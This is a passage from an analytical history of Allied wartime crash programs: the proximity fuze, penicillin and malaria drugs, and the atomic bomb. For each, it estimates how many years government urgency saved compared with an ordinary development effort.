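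The first major exception came in the summer of 1944, when Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The British moved their guns to the coast, where unexploded shells would fall into the sea. Howeth reports that the defenders destroyed 24 percent of the bombs they engaged in the first week and 79 percent in the last month. The fuze explains only part of this improvement, since the guns also had better positions and new radar. In December 1944 the Allies lifted the remaining restrictions, and their artillery used the fuze against German troops in the Battle of the Bulge.

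Almost two years passed between the *Helena*'s success and unrestricted use. Secrecy explains only part of this delay, because a fuze small and simple enough for army artillery went into production only in September 1943. From then on, the armies built up stockpiles they could not use. The ban probably delayed the fuze's use on land by about a year. The fear behind the ban was reasonable, since a postwar APL report in the Naval Historical Center's collection still rated the Army's fuzes as relatively vulnerable to countermeasures. It is impossible to tell whether the ban saved lives overall, because nobody knows how quickly Germany could have exploited a captured fuze.

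### How much time the program saved

The program took 29 months, or 2.4 years, from its start to the fuze's first use in combat. Germany's work was too scattered to be a fair baseline, though its failure after about a dozen years would imply a compression factor of at least 5. The British forecast that nobody could build the fuze during the war implies a baseline of at least five years from August 1940, and so a factor of 2 or more. That forecast was probably too pessimistic, since hearing-aid makers were already shrinking their tubes and Pye had a rugged tube within two years with far fewer resources than Section T.

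An ordinary, competently run military program might have taken 4.5 to 7.5 years. Most of the difference would have come from slower testing and from waiting for a reliable design before building factories. On that guess, the crash program saved about two to five years, a compression factor of roughly 2 to 3. Counting from Butement's proposal in October 1939 instead lowers the factor to between 1.7 and 2.6. A longer baseline is possible, because without a war perhaps no navy would have paid for the attempt. But that comparison would include the war's effect on demand for the fuze as well as the effect of speeding up its development.

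## Penicillin and malaria drugs, 1939–1945

Penicillin, which certain molds produce, kills many of the bacteria that cause wound infections, pneumonia and blood poisoning. Unlike the proximity fuze, which had to be invented before anyone could manufacture it, penicillin already existed when the American government took it up in 1941. Doctors had seen it work in patients, but nobody could make enough of it. The wartime malaria program, which the same agency ran, was instead looking for a drug that nobody yet had.

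### The slow decade

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a stray mold had cleared the bacteria around it on a culture plate. His report of June 1929 mentioned medical use only in passing. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants could not isolate the substance because it was unstable, and the biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed to purify it. Mailer and Mason add in *Penicillin* that the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1935 drew interest away from other ways of killing germs. The US Department of Agriculture had received Fleming's mold in 1930 but did little with it apart from one researcher's laboratory work.

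Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. Their team grew the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns, and needed up to 500 liters of its broth a week. In 1940 they showed that penicillin protected mice from deadly streptococci. In February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection, who improved remarkably within days but died when the supply ran out. The drug was so scarce that the team recovered it from patients' urine and reused it.

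Oxford went from purification to a first patient in about two years, in wartime and with modest funds, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from neglect. Sampat (2015) points out in *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals* that Fleming had no training in biochemistry. Few people with that training were working on penicillin.

Several British companies tried to produce penicillin, but the country's chemical industry was fully occupied with the war and exposed to bombing. In the summer of 1941, Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help.

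### Two routes to one drug

Florey took his case to an old friend, Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired OSRD's Committee on Medical Research (CMR). Richards promised to do everything he could to speed up production, and the committee backed two routes at once.

The first task was to grow the mold in bulk and extract the penicillin. This required a mold that made more of the drug, better nutrients, vessels larger than laboratory flasks, and a way to keep out bacteria, which could destroy a whole batch in three hours. Even in 1944, penicillin made up only a few thousandths of one percent of the broth.

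The second route was synthesis, or building the molecule from simpler chemicals without any mold. Chemists first had to work out how its atoms were arranged, which nobody knew in 1941, and then find a series of reactions that would produce that arrangement.

Richards and other CMR leaders expected synthesis to be the cheaper and more practical way to make penicillin. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, reports that they favored it from the beginning and gave it more money. Bush, OSRD's head, wanted to continue work on both synthetic and natural penicillin. "Synthesis may make all this obsolete, but it may not," he wrote of the natural penicillin work.

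### From flasks to tanks

Heatley joined the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which specialized in fermentation. Within weeks, his colleague Andrew Moyer raised the penicillin yield by feeding the mold lactose instead of sucrose. Moyer then added corn-steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch manufacture, and the yield rose about tenfold.

The Oxford mold grew on the surface of its broth, so doubling production meant doubling the number of trays or flasks. Production would be far easier to scale up with a mold that grew throughout a stirred and aerated tank, but Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin that way. The Peoria staff found a strain that did better and then searched the world for others. The best came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that this strain produced six times as much penicillin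 as Fleming's. Other laboratories improved it with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

Drug companies were slow to commit. Merck and Pfizer feared that the mold would contaminate their other products, and they wanted more evidence from Peoria. When CMR called four companies together in October 1941, three would not promise to share information. Merck was willing but worried that an agreement between competitors would break antitrust law. The mood changed at a second meeting, ten days after Pearl Harbor, when Peoria's Robert Coghill described the results with corn-steep liquor. George Merck replied that if his own laboratories could confirm them, industry could make the kilogram of penicillin that Florey wanted.

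CMR then helped the companies get antitrust waivers and passed reports among them. Merck and Squibb agreed in February 1942 to exchange research and production information, and Pfizer joined them that September. The sharing was never complete. Bush complained that the companies cooperated only "after a fashion", and Albert Elder, who coordinated the later production program, thought freer exchange would have brought faster progress. But the companies were paying for their own research on natural penicillin, so the government had limited power to make them share the results.

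In March 1942 doctors treated the first patient with American penicillin, using half the country's supply. Over the next year or so, 22 specialists tested the drug on infections that sulfa drugs had failed to cure. The Army began its first study of wounded soldiers in April 1943. By July, before the results were published, the War Production Board had taken control of the whole supply and was organizing mass production, so testing and factory building overlapped.

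The board considered more than 175 companies and chose about 20. It gave them top priority for building materials and equipment, though they sometimes had to compete for these with Manhattan Project laboratories, according to MIT Technology Review. Gross and Sampat put spending on plants at $30 million, nearly three-quarters of it private. The government encouraged private investment by letting companies write off the cost quickly against tax and by paying prices that covered their costs plus a profit.

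The companies still had to make the tank method work on an industrial scale. Air bubbling through corn-steep liquor caused severe foaming until Squibb found an additive that stopped it. The tanks needed new cooling and stirring systems, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin. Pfizer already had some of the necessary skills because it had been using another mold to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts. On 1 March 1944, Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant for making penicillin in tanks. Its fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks were soon producing more in a month than the company had made in all of 1943, according to the American Chemical Society (2008).

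### Output and price

Manufacturers measured penicillin in units of antibacterial strength, and treating one patient took about a million units. Gross and Sampat, following Baxter's 1946 history, report that the United States produced 425 million units in December 1943, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

The first figure, 425 million units, cannot be right for December 1943. The American Chemical Society gives a total of 21 billion units for that year, an average of 1.75 billion a month. Output was also climbing steeply. According to HistoryNet, production in July alone equaled that of the previous six months combined, so December should have been one of the year's best months.

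The published figure is probably for the middle of 1943. In June 1944 Time's *Science* page reported that American plants had made 100 billion units in May, 250 times as much as a year earlier. That implies about 400 million in May 1943. If output then grew at a steady rate to bring the 1943 total to 21 billion, December's output was about 7 billion, some 17 times the published figure.

| Month | Output (billion units) | Patients it could treat |
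|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | 0.4 | 400 |
| December 1943 (estimate) | 7 | 7,000 |
| May 1944 | 100 | 100,000 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 | Nearly 650,000 |

Output in the final surge rose more than 270-fold in about a year, not in six months as the published dates suggest. That is still extraordinary for a product that had to be made in new factories.

There was not yet enough penicillin for both Allied troops and civilians in 1943, though Gross and Sampat also write that there was. From July 1943 the War Production Board reserved the entire supply for the armed forces, the Public Health Service and research, according to *Penicillin and the American Public*. Limited sales through hospitals began in May 1944, when *Time* reported that production was still far behind demand. Ordinary pharmacies could sell the drug from March 1945.

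The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 in 1943 to less than a dollar by the end of the war, and to under ten cents by 1949. Time magazine attributed much of the early fall to growing the mold in tanks, which saved labor and cut the growing cycle from six days to three.

### The synthesis that did not arrive

For the synthetic route, CMR enlisted nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several companies had already started, so CMR gave them unfunded contracts. The contracts required monthly reports and let each company patent its discoveries if it licensed them to the government and the other contractors at reasonable royalties.

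Some of the chemists promised results within months, but they had no synthetic penicillin to offer by the end of the war. Penicillin contains an unusual, easily broken ring of four atoms, and chemists did not settle the molecule's structure until 1945. For much of the war they also had too little natural penicillin to experiment on, and British and American teams did not share enough of what they learned. The Committee on Medical Research (CMR) closed the synthesis program once natural penicillin was plentiful.

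After the war a team under Vincent du Vigneaud made a few crystals of one type of penicillin, as Time reported. John Sheehan, a chemist who had worked at Merck, concluded that no existing technique would give a practical synthesis. He began looking for new ones at MIT in 1948 and succeeded in 1957. Wartime research on penicillin's structure helped later chemists create improved penicillins but contributed nothing to the wartime supply.

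The effort to synthesize penicillin may even have reduced its supply. A company's fermentation plant could become worthless if the chemists succeeded, and some historians believe that this fear slowed investment. In Nelson's fighter example, the Air Force paid for every prototype, so work on one design could not discourage investment in another. With penicillin, the government encouraged both routes but left private companies to bear most of the cost of fermentation.

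The damage was probably small. Companies had little reason to build large plants until the tank method was ready, and by June 1944 they had built $20 million worth. Any serious delay must have come in 1942 and 1943, and the tax relief and generous prices would have limited it. But without the natural route, CMR's preference for synthesis would have left the Allies with almost no penicillin.

### The search for a malaria drug

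General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded Allied forces in the Pacific, warned that for every division facing the enemy he might have a second in the hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. The standard treatment was quinine, which came from the bark of the cinchona tree, and Japan cut off nearly all the American supply when it captured Java in 1942.

German chemists had developed a substitute, atabrine, between the wars, and American companies had been selling a copy since the early 1930s. But it upset the stomach and discolored the skin, and soldiers believed that it made them impotent. Some people suspected that the Germans had written their patent to mislead the Americans about how to make the drug. Commanders hesitated to force their men to take it.

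CMR devoted more than 20 percent of its budget to malaria, mostly to look for a better drug. Companies and universities supplied compounds, and a central board kept track of them so that laboratories would not repeat one another's work or leave obvious gaps. To persuade companies to contribute, the board let them submit some compounds in confidence. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people.

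One historian wrote that malaria research moved faster in one year than in the previous ten. Even so, the research did not produce a new drug in time for the troops, though it identified chloroquine, which became an outstanding treatment soon after the war.

Atabrine was the drug that protected the troops. CMR had also paid for studies of the American version's purity, its side effects and the best way to give it. By 1943 these studies had shown that it was relatively safe and had established doses that balanced benefits against side effects. MacArthur then in effect ordered his men to take it, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply. Baxter concluded that if doctors had known in 1941 what they knew about atabrine in 1944, the loss of quinine would have been no concern.

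His remark is also a criticism of the program's priorities. The most urgent question concerned atabrine, a drug that any American pharmacist could have ordered ten years earlier. Dosing studies were much cheaper than a search through thousands of chemicals, and focusing on them earlier might have spared many soldiers a bout of malaria. But in 1941 nobody could be sure that atabrine would prove safe, so it made sense to look for alternatives as well.

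### Testing on prisoners and patients

Part of the program's speed came from experimenting on people who were in a poor position to refuse. Gross and Sampat note that universities did not yet have the review boards that now examine experiments on human subjects. The historian David Rothman, whose work they cite, described in *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) how malaria researchers infected prisoners at Stateville Penitentiary and psychiatric patients at Manteno State Hospital, both in Illinois, to test drugs on them.

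Deliberate infection removes some of a trial's serial time, because doctors don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. They can also choose when to infect each person and watch the drug's effects closely. The prisoners had formally volunteered, but they depended on the authorities for every comfort and any hope of early release, so their choice was not free in the ordinary sense. Severely ill psychiatric patients could hardly consent at all.

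The researchers could point to the soldiers risking their lives and to how many a better drug might save. That argument is weaker in hindsight, since no new compound from the search reached the troops during the war. Even if one had, the patients would still have had no choice. The case also shows why saving time does not always improve efficiency, because the program went faster by shifting a burden onto people whom its planners did not have to ask.

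### Making more of a known drug and finding a new one

Natural penicillin was already known, and its shortage could be measured. Each change to the mold, its food or its container could raise the yield, and these gains multiplied together. Coghill estimated that Peoria's methods had sped up production 150-fold. Even partial success was useful immediately, because doubling the yield doubled the number of patients who could be treated. Good results also persuaded companies to invest more.

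Partial progress toward synthesis brought no such benefits. A chemist who had completed nine steps out of ten still had no penicillin, and nobody could tell how many steps were needed until the structure was known. Adding laboratories allowed chemists to explore more possibilities but could not supply a technique that chemistry still lacked.

Many laboratories could share the search for malaria drugs, but nobody could predict when they would find a good one, and every promising compound had to be tested in animals and then in people before the Army could use it. Research on atabrine had the advantage of starting with an existing drug.

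CMR's vaccine work followed the same pattern. Scientists had isolated the influenza virus and learned to grow it before the war. Two years after CMR's efforts began, the United States could produce 10 million doses of influenza vaccine for the Army. Work on anthrax achieved less because, as Sampat reports, it lacked comparable earlier research.

The distinction is one of degree, because mass-producing penicillin also required discoveries that nobody could have guaranteed, including the cantaloupe mold. But the program's researchers could measure their progress from month to month, and they already knew that the drug worked.

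### How much time the programs saved

The penicillin timeline here starts with Richards's promise in the summer of 1941. Pfizer's large plant opened about 2.7 years later, and unrestricted sale began about 3.7 years after the promise.

The slow decade before 1939 is a poor baseline, because by 1941 the Oxford trials had shown what penicillin could do. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had all done some research on it before Florey arrived, so American industry would probably have developed it eventually. Gaynes reports that a Dutch group, using its own methods, was selling penicillin in 1946. This suggests a modest effort could succeed fairly soon, though supplying a small market is much easier than supplying several armies.

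Without an emergency program, companies would have had less reason to share results or to build plants before the tests were finished, and they would have worried more that synthetic penicillin would make fermentation plants obsolete. Penicillin might then have taken six to nine years from 1941 to become available without restriction in the United States.

| Goal | Time taken from 1941 | Likely time without the program | Years saved | Compression factor |
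|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural penicillin on unrestricted sale | 3.7 years | 6 to 9 years | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Atabrine with a reliable dose, in general military use | About 2 years | 4 to 6 years | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Chloroquine ready for use | About 5 years | 8 to 15 years | 3 to 10 | 1.6 to 3 |
| Practical synthesis of penicillin | 16 years | Unknown | None during the war | Unknown |

If the clock starts with Fleming's report in 1929 instead, the factor for natural penicillin falls to between 1.1 and 1.3.

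The estimate for atabrine is less certain. Doctors had used the drug for about ten years without working out the right dose, but malaria was under control in the United States and few had a pressing reason to try. The figure of four to six years is a guess at how long a small, steadily funded research group would have needed. The figures for chloroquine are even less certain, because the prewar search was too disorganized and poorly funded to be a fair comparison.

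## The atomic bomb, 1938–1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When an uncharged particle called a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

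Most of the effort went into making the explosive material. One candidate was uranium-235, an isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic weight) that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Separating it required huge plants because it is chemically identical to the rest and only about one percent lighter. The other candidate was plutonium, an artificial element that forms from ordinary uranium inside a nuclear reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction. Extracting plutonium chemically was far easier than separating uranium isotopes, but in 1941 nobody had yet built a reactor.

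### Three slow years

In October 1939 an adviser brought President Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein, who warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) took over the committee that June, but the work stayed small and was done mostly in university laboratories.

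Work moved ahead in Britain, where two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need much less uranium-235 than most people had supposed. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Briggs filed his copy of the British findings without showing it to his scientists. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Oliphant went straight to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading American nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley and who then took up the cause in Washington.

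Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, had already asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice twice that year. The first panel did not expect a bomb before 1945, and the second could not promise any immediate use for the research. The British estimate changed his mind.

| Date | Event | Months before the first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 79 |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt appoints the Uranium Committee | 69 |
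| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to move as fast as possible | 45 |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command | 34 |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first chain reaction | 31 |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 31 |
| September 1944 | The first large reactor starts up | 10 |
| 16 July 1945 | First test | 0 |

How long the bomb took depends on the starting point. It took more than six and a half years from the discovery of fission, 45 months from Roosevelt's instruction to Bush, and two and a half years from the approval of the plants. Roosevelt's instruction covered only research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to report back before starting production.

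In the summer of 1942, the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name, while OSRD kept the university research. In September the Army gave overall command to Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Ord calculates that the government spent about $15 million in the three years before this point and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

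### Five methods, cut to three

In May 1942 Bush's advisers were considering four main methods of making bomb material. Three separated uranium-235, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor that used graphite to slow its neutrons. A reactor using heavy water, a rare form of water, instead of graphite was a fifth possibility. The advisers could not tell which method was best, so they recommended pushing all four toward production at once, whatever the cost.

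Groves wanted a decision by the end of 1942. That November, he and the project's other leaders dropped the centrifuge and went ahead with three other methods.

| Method | How it works | Decision in late 1942 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through porous barriers, the lighter isotope slightly faster | Full-scale plant | Started January 1945 |
| Electromagnetic | Magnets bend beams of the two isotopes by different amounts | Full-scale plant | Started November 1943 |
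| Graphite reactor | Makes plutonium | Full-scale plant | Started September 1944 |
| Centrifuge | Spinning pushes the heavier isotope outward | Dropped | Research faded out by about the end of 1943 |
| Heavy-water reactor | Makes plutonium | Kept as a backup | A small one ran in May 1944 |

The favored method changed so often that choosing only one would have been reckless. In the autumn of 1942 the scientific committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, until James Conant, the chairman of the NDRC, dissuaded it. Weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence could produce enough uranium to matter. By the late summer of 1943 Groves had doubled the size of the electromagnetic plant and given gaseous diffusion a smaller role, because nobody could make a good enough barrier. Both methods were in trouble in early 1944.

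A sixth method, which the project had passed over, helped rescue the effort. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was separating isotopes by thermal diffusion, which uses the temperature difference between a hot wall and a cold one. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's work until Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, wrote to him in April 1944. Thermal diffusion worked well for the first small step of enrichment, though it could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. Groves ordered a plant with more than 2,000 columns and gave the builder ninety days. The three uranium plants eventually worked largely in sequence, each further enriching the product of the one before.

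The uranium methods turned out to be worth more in combination than any of them was alone, unlike the rival prototypes in Nelson's fighter example. Ord notes that the project's leaders understood this only very late. If they had stopped treating the methods as rivals a year earlier, the thermal plant, which cost only about one percent of the budget, might have been ready in time to make a larger difference.

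The uranium and plutonium routes remained alternatives, since either could supply a bomb. According to Ord, the first uranium bomb and the first plutonium bomb were finished within three days of each other, and the uranium route cost about three times as much. In hindsight, the government could have skipped uranium, saved more than half the money it spent and had a bomb just as soon. But the plutonium route nearly failed in 1944, and nobody in 1942 could have known which route to give up.

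### Building before the research was finished

The project overlapped its stages more boldly than the penicillin or fuze programs had. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that its first section had to be running by 1 July, although the design of its main component was still changing. They broke ground on 18 February. Soon the builders were working faster than the draftsmen could supply blueprints.

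No pilot plant had tested the equipment, and the first section failed almost as soon as it started. Tanks leaked, welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the section down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed most of these faults, but it would probably have taken most of a year to build and run, so skipping it still saved time.

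The project skipped the pilot stage for its uranium plants but not for plutonium, although Gosling writes that it eliminated the stage entirely. DuPont, the chemical company that built the production reactors, insisted on a smaller reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge. Construction began there in February 1943, the same month the government started buying land for the full-scale plant at Hanford, Washington. The small reactor used air as a coolant and the large ones used water, so it was a poor test of their cooling systems.

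The pilot plant also exposed a flaw in the bomb design. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos tested its plutonium, the first made in a reactor, and found that it would not work in the simple type of bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around a much harder design. Hanford did not send its first plutonium to Los Alamos until February 1945. Waiting for it would have delayed the discovery by at least half a year, and the plutonium bomb would almost certainly not have been ready before the war ended. A pilot plant is therefore worth the time it takes when it can reveal a mistake in the whole plan, but less so when it would only find leaks that workers can repair.

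Groves also used deadlines to force decisions. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists one week to settle on a reactor design, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none. They chose a helium-cooled design. By the following February DuPont's engineers had abandoned it for a water-cooled one, which they built. The deadline led to the wrong choice, but it gave engineers a specific design to work on and find faults in.

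### Cost, workforce and power

Ord puts the cost of the atomic bomb program up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including the special bombers. Gosling puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Ord's total equals about 0.75 percent of one year's gross domestic product (GDP), or the cost of nine days of the American war effort. Annual spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944.

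| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium separation and the pilot reactor) | 60 percent |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 20 percent |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4 percent |
| Other research and development | 4 percent |
| Bombers and training | 4 percent |
| Everything else | 8 percent |

About two-thirds of the money went to construction. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, or almost one American in a thousand. So many workers quit the remote and crowded sites that about 500,000 people passed through the project, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the number at well over 600,000. At Hanford, DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work.

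Within two days of his appointment, Groves had bought the Oak Ridge site, which his predecessor had hesitated to buy, and secured a higher priority for materials. The project eventually had priority over every other wartime program. Wellerstein writes that in 1943 it used roughly half of the Army's construction labor and steel. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent the project more than 12,000 tons of silver to use in its magnets instead.

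The electromagnetic plant produced its first material nine months after groundbreaking. Hanford went from buying land to running a reactor in about 19 months. The gaseous diffusion plant also took about 19 months from the first site work to the first gas, although its builders began without a working barrier. They started its power station, which became the largest steam-electric plant in the world, in June 1943 and had almost completed it a year later.

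*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts Oak Ridge's share of US electricity at close to one percent, and Wellerstein agrees. Gosling's claim that Oak Ridge was using one-seventh of the country's electricity by the end of the war cannot be right. The paper reports that the United States generated about 270 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a seventh would be nearly 39 billion. The electromagnetic plant used 1.85 billion in almost two years. The difference matters when using the project to judge how much generating capacity a government can build quickly. The Manhattan Project needed a large new power station and a good site near existing dams, but it did not have to rebuild the national grid.

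The hurry caused other harm. About 3,000 people at Oak Ridge had to leave their homes within weeks. Hanford's managers stored radioactive waste in makeshift ways, intending to deal with it properly later. Their successors did the same for decades, and Wellerstein writes that the site is regarded as the most contaminated in the country.

### What still took its own time

One sequence of steps took up 29 of the 31 months that remained after Roosevelt approved the plants. DuPont needed 19 months to get the first Hanford reactor running. The first plutonium reached Los Alamos about five months later, because the uranium had to spend months in the reactor and then weeks losing its most intense radioactivity before chemists could process it. It took another five months before there was enough plutonium for a test and the bomb was ready. More physicists at Los Alamos could have done little to shorten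 this sequence.

Money had little effect on some of the research either. The barrier for gaseous diffusion had to resist corrosion and contain millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Groves ordered a crash program on the barrier alone, but the plant still could not start until 1945.

Ord separates the bomb's prerequisites into "insight" and "grind". Grind is steady work, such as running the separation plants, that a government can speed up with money and labor. Insight comes from a few very able people and may come suddenly or not at all. All the scientific work made up about 8 percent of the total cost, but the supply of scientists was nearly fixed, and the project had to compete for them with radar and other programs. The Atomic Heritage Foundation told Ord that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

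Official forecasts slipped as the engineers learned more. The British expected a bomb by about the middle of 1943. In March 1942 Bush thought 1944 was possible, and in December he told Roosevelt to expect the first bombs in the first half of 1945. The project missed even that date by a few weeks. These forecasts already assumed an all-out effort, so they cannot serve as the baseline for measuring the speedup.

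### Would an earlier start have brought an earlier bomb?

The three years of committees look like a waste. Popp and his coauthors think that a well-organized and well-funded program could have done the basic research of 1939 to 1942 much faster. They point out that Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days for the calculation that changed British policy. The Americans overlooked an idea essential to a uranium bomb for two years, then learned it from the British.

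But an earlier committee would not have helped. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), Wellerstein argues that Einstein's letter may have made little difference, because the committee it led to mainly produced reports, which by early 1941 had persuaded the government's science administrators that no bomb was likely soon. The push that mattered came from the British in 1941. Wellerstein also thinks that a more ordinary review, consulting more people, could easily have delayed or prevented the American bomb. Bush dealt directly with Roosevelt, who approved the program, apparently without asking anyone else.

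Suppose Roosevelt had given his instruction about 15 months earlier, in the summer of 1940, soon after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. Some of that time would have been lost because nobody had yet made plutonium, no separation method worked beyond the laboratory, and the United States was still at peace. A reasonable guess is that the bomb would have been ready six to twelve months earlier, between the summer of 1944 and the beginning of 1945.

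### Did dropping the centrifuge cost a year?

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford blames the delay on a single decision. In *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a Scientific American interview about his novel on the subject, he says Groves should have kept the centrifuge instead of gaseous diffusion. He thinks six more months would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems "without question", and the Americans would have had a bomb in the spring of 1944. Benford heard the argument from Edward Teller, who had worked on the bomb, and Benford's father-in-law had done the calculations for the centrifuge.

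Ord is right that the centrifuge was a good method. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work after the war, and the machines became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord says the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. He blames the wartime failure on teams that settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it.

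Popp and his coauthors are more skeptical. They attribute the success of modern centrifuges to years of work on materials. In 1942 the test centrifuges kept shaking themselves apart, and by the estimates of the time, tens of thousands would be needed.

Benford's dates are hard to defend even if the engineers had succeeded on his schedule. They would have had a working machine in about May 1943. If the plant had then taken 19 months to start up, like Hanford and the gaseous diffusion plant, it would have been ready at the end of 1944. It could have delivered material in early 1944 only if it had matched the electromagnetic plant's nine months and avoided the breakdowns that followed there. A gain of a few months is believable, but a full year would have required everything to go right.

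A better criticism of Groves's decision is that letting the centrifuge research fade out was a false economy, even though dropping the production plant was sensible. A second centrifuge team with freedom to rethink the design would have cost very little compared with gaseous diffusion, which alone took 26 percent of the budget.

### What happened in other countries

The war's other major powers all looked into atomic bombs, so comparing them is something of a natural experiment. Ord lays out the prerequisites as a tree. At some points a country needed every branch, such as both the idea of a chain reaction and political backing, and at others any one branch was enough. He then asks where each country got stuck. Several programs stalled at cheap steps that needed an insight, before they reached the expensive ones.

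**Germany** had a secret uranium project by 1939. In early 1942 its Army Ordnance Office reviewed the work, concluded that it would not affect the war, and handed it back to a civilian research council. Wellerstein considers this a reasonable decision about risk and resources by people who knew a bomb was feasible. Popp and his coauthors reply that the German physicists never worked out how a bomb would function, so officials lacked the information to make a real decision. Both accounts agree that Germany never began a program to build a bomb. The uranium project cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

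Comparison with the German work also gives the best available measure of how much commitment could speed up progress. In the middle of 1942, American and German reactor experiments were roughly level, and both had just shown that neutrons could multiply. Fermi's team reached a self-sustaining chain reaction about six months later, using some 400 tons of graphite and more than 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. The Germans had still not reached one in the spring of 1945. That would imply a compression factor of more than 5 for this step. Bombing, sabotage and shortages of heavy water account for some of the gap, so the effect of the American commitment was smaller than this factor suggests.

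**Japan** split its work between an army project and a navy project. It had about 100 researchers and several cyclotrons, which physicists used to study nuclei, but little uranium. It could not keep the work a high priority as shortages worsened. Japan never came near a bomb, and its program provides little evidence about how long building one should take.

**The Soviet Union** put its program aside when Germany invaded in 1941 and resumed it in 1943 with about 20 scientists. It expanded the work enormously right after Hiroshima and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Its scientists had a lot of help. Spies told them about plutonium and pointed them toward a reactor design that did not need separated uranium. Uranium captured in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, according to Igor Kurchatov, the program's head. The American government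 also published a long technical account of its own bomb project in August 1945.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. That seems about right, although the published account would have supplied some of the same information. On that estimate, the Soviets would have needed five or six years after Hiroshima to build a bomb without spies. They would still have known the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible.

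**Britain** had the best theory in 1941 but could not spare the factories, and its scientists joined the American project. After the war the United States stopped sharing its results. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, five years and nine months later. Many British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so the time went mostly on building plants and relearning what the Americans withheld.

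### How much time the program saved

Neither the Soviet nor the British program was an ordinary peacetime effort. The Soviets ran a crash program with stolen information, and the British gave theirs high priority though their government was short of money. Both governments knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to build one. Wellerstein notes that no country has yet matched the American pace, even with the American example to follow. A first attempt in peacetime would surely have taken longer than four to six years.

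In peacetime, the Americans would probably have finished the reactor research before designing a plant, then built a pilot plant for one method, run it for a year or two, and tried another method if the results were poor. If they had started in October 1941, this could have taken eight years with steady funding and few mistakes, or plausibly fifteen if the money had come slowly. The first bomb would then have arrived between 1949 and 1956.

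| Clock starts at | Time taken | Likely time without the program | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6.6 years | 10.8 to 17.8 years | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Roosevelt's instruction, October 1941 | 3.75 years | 8 to 15 years | 2.1 to 4 |

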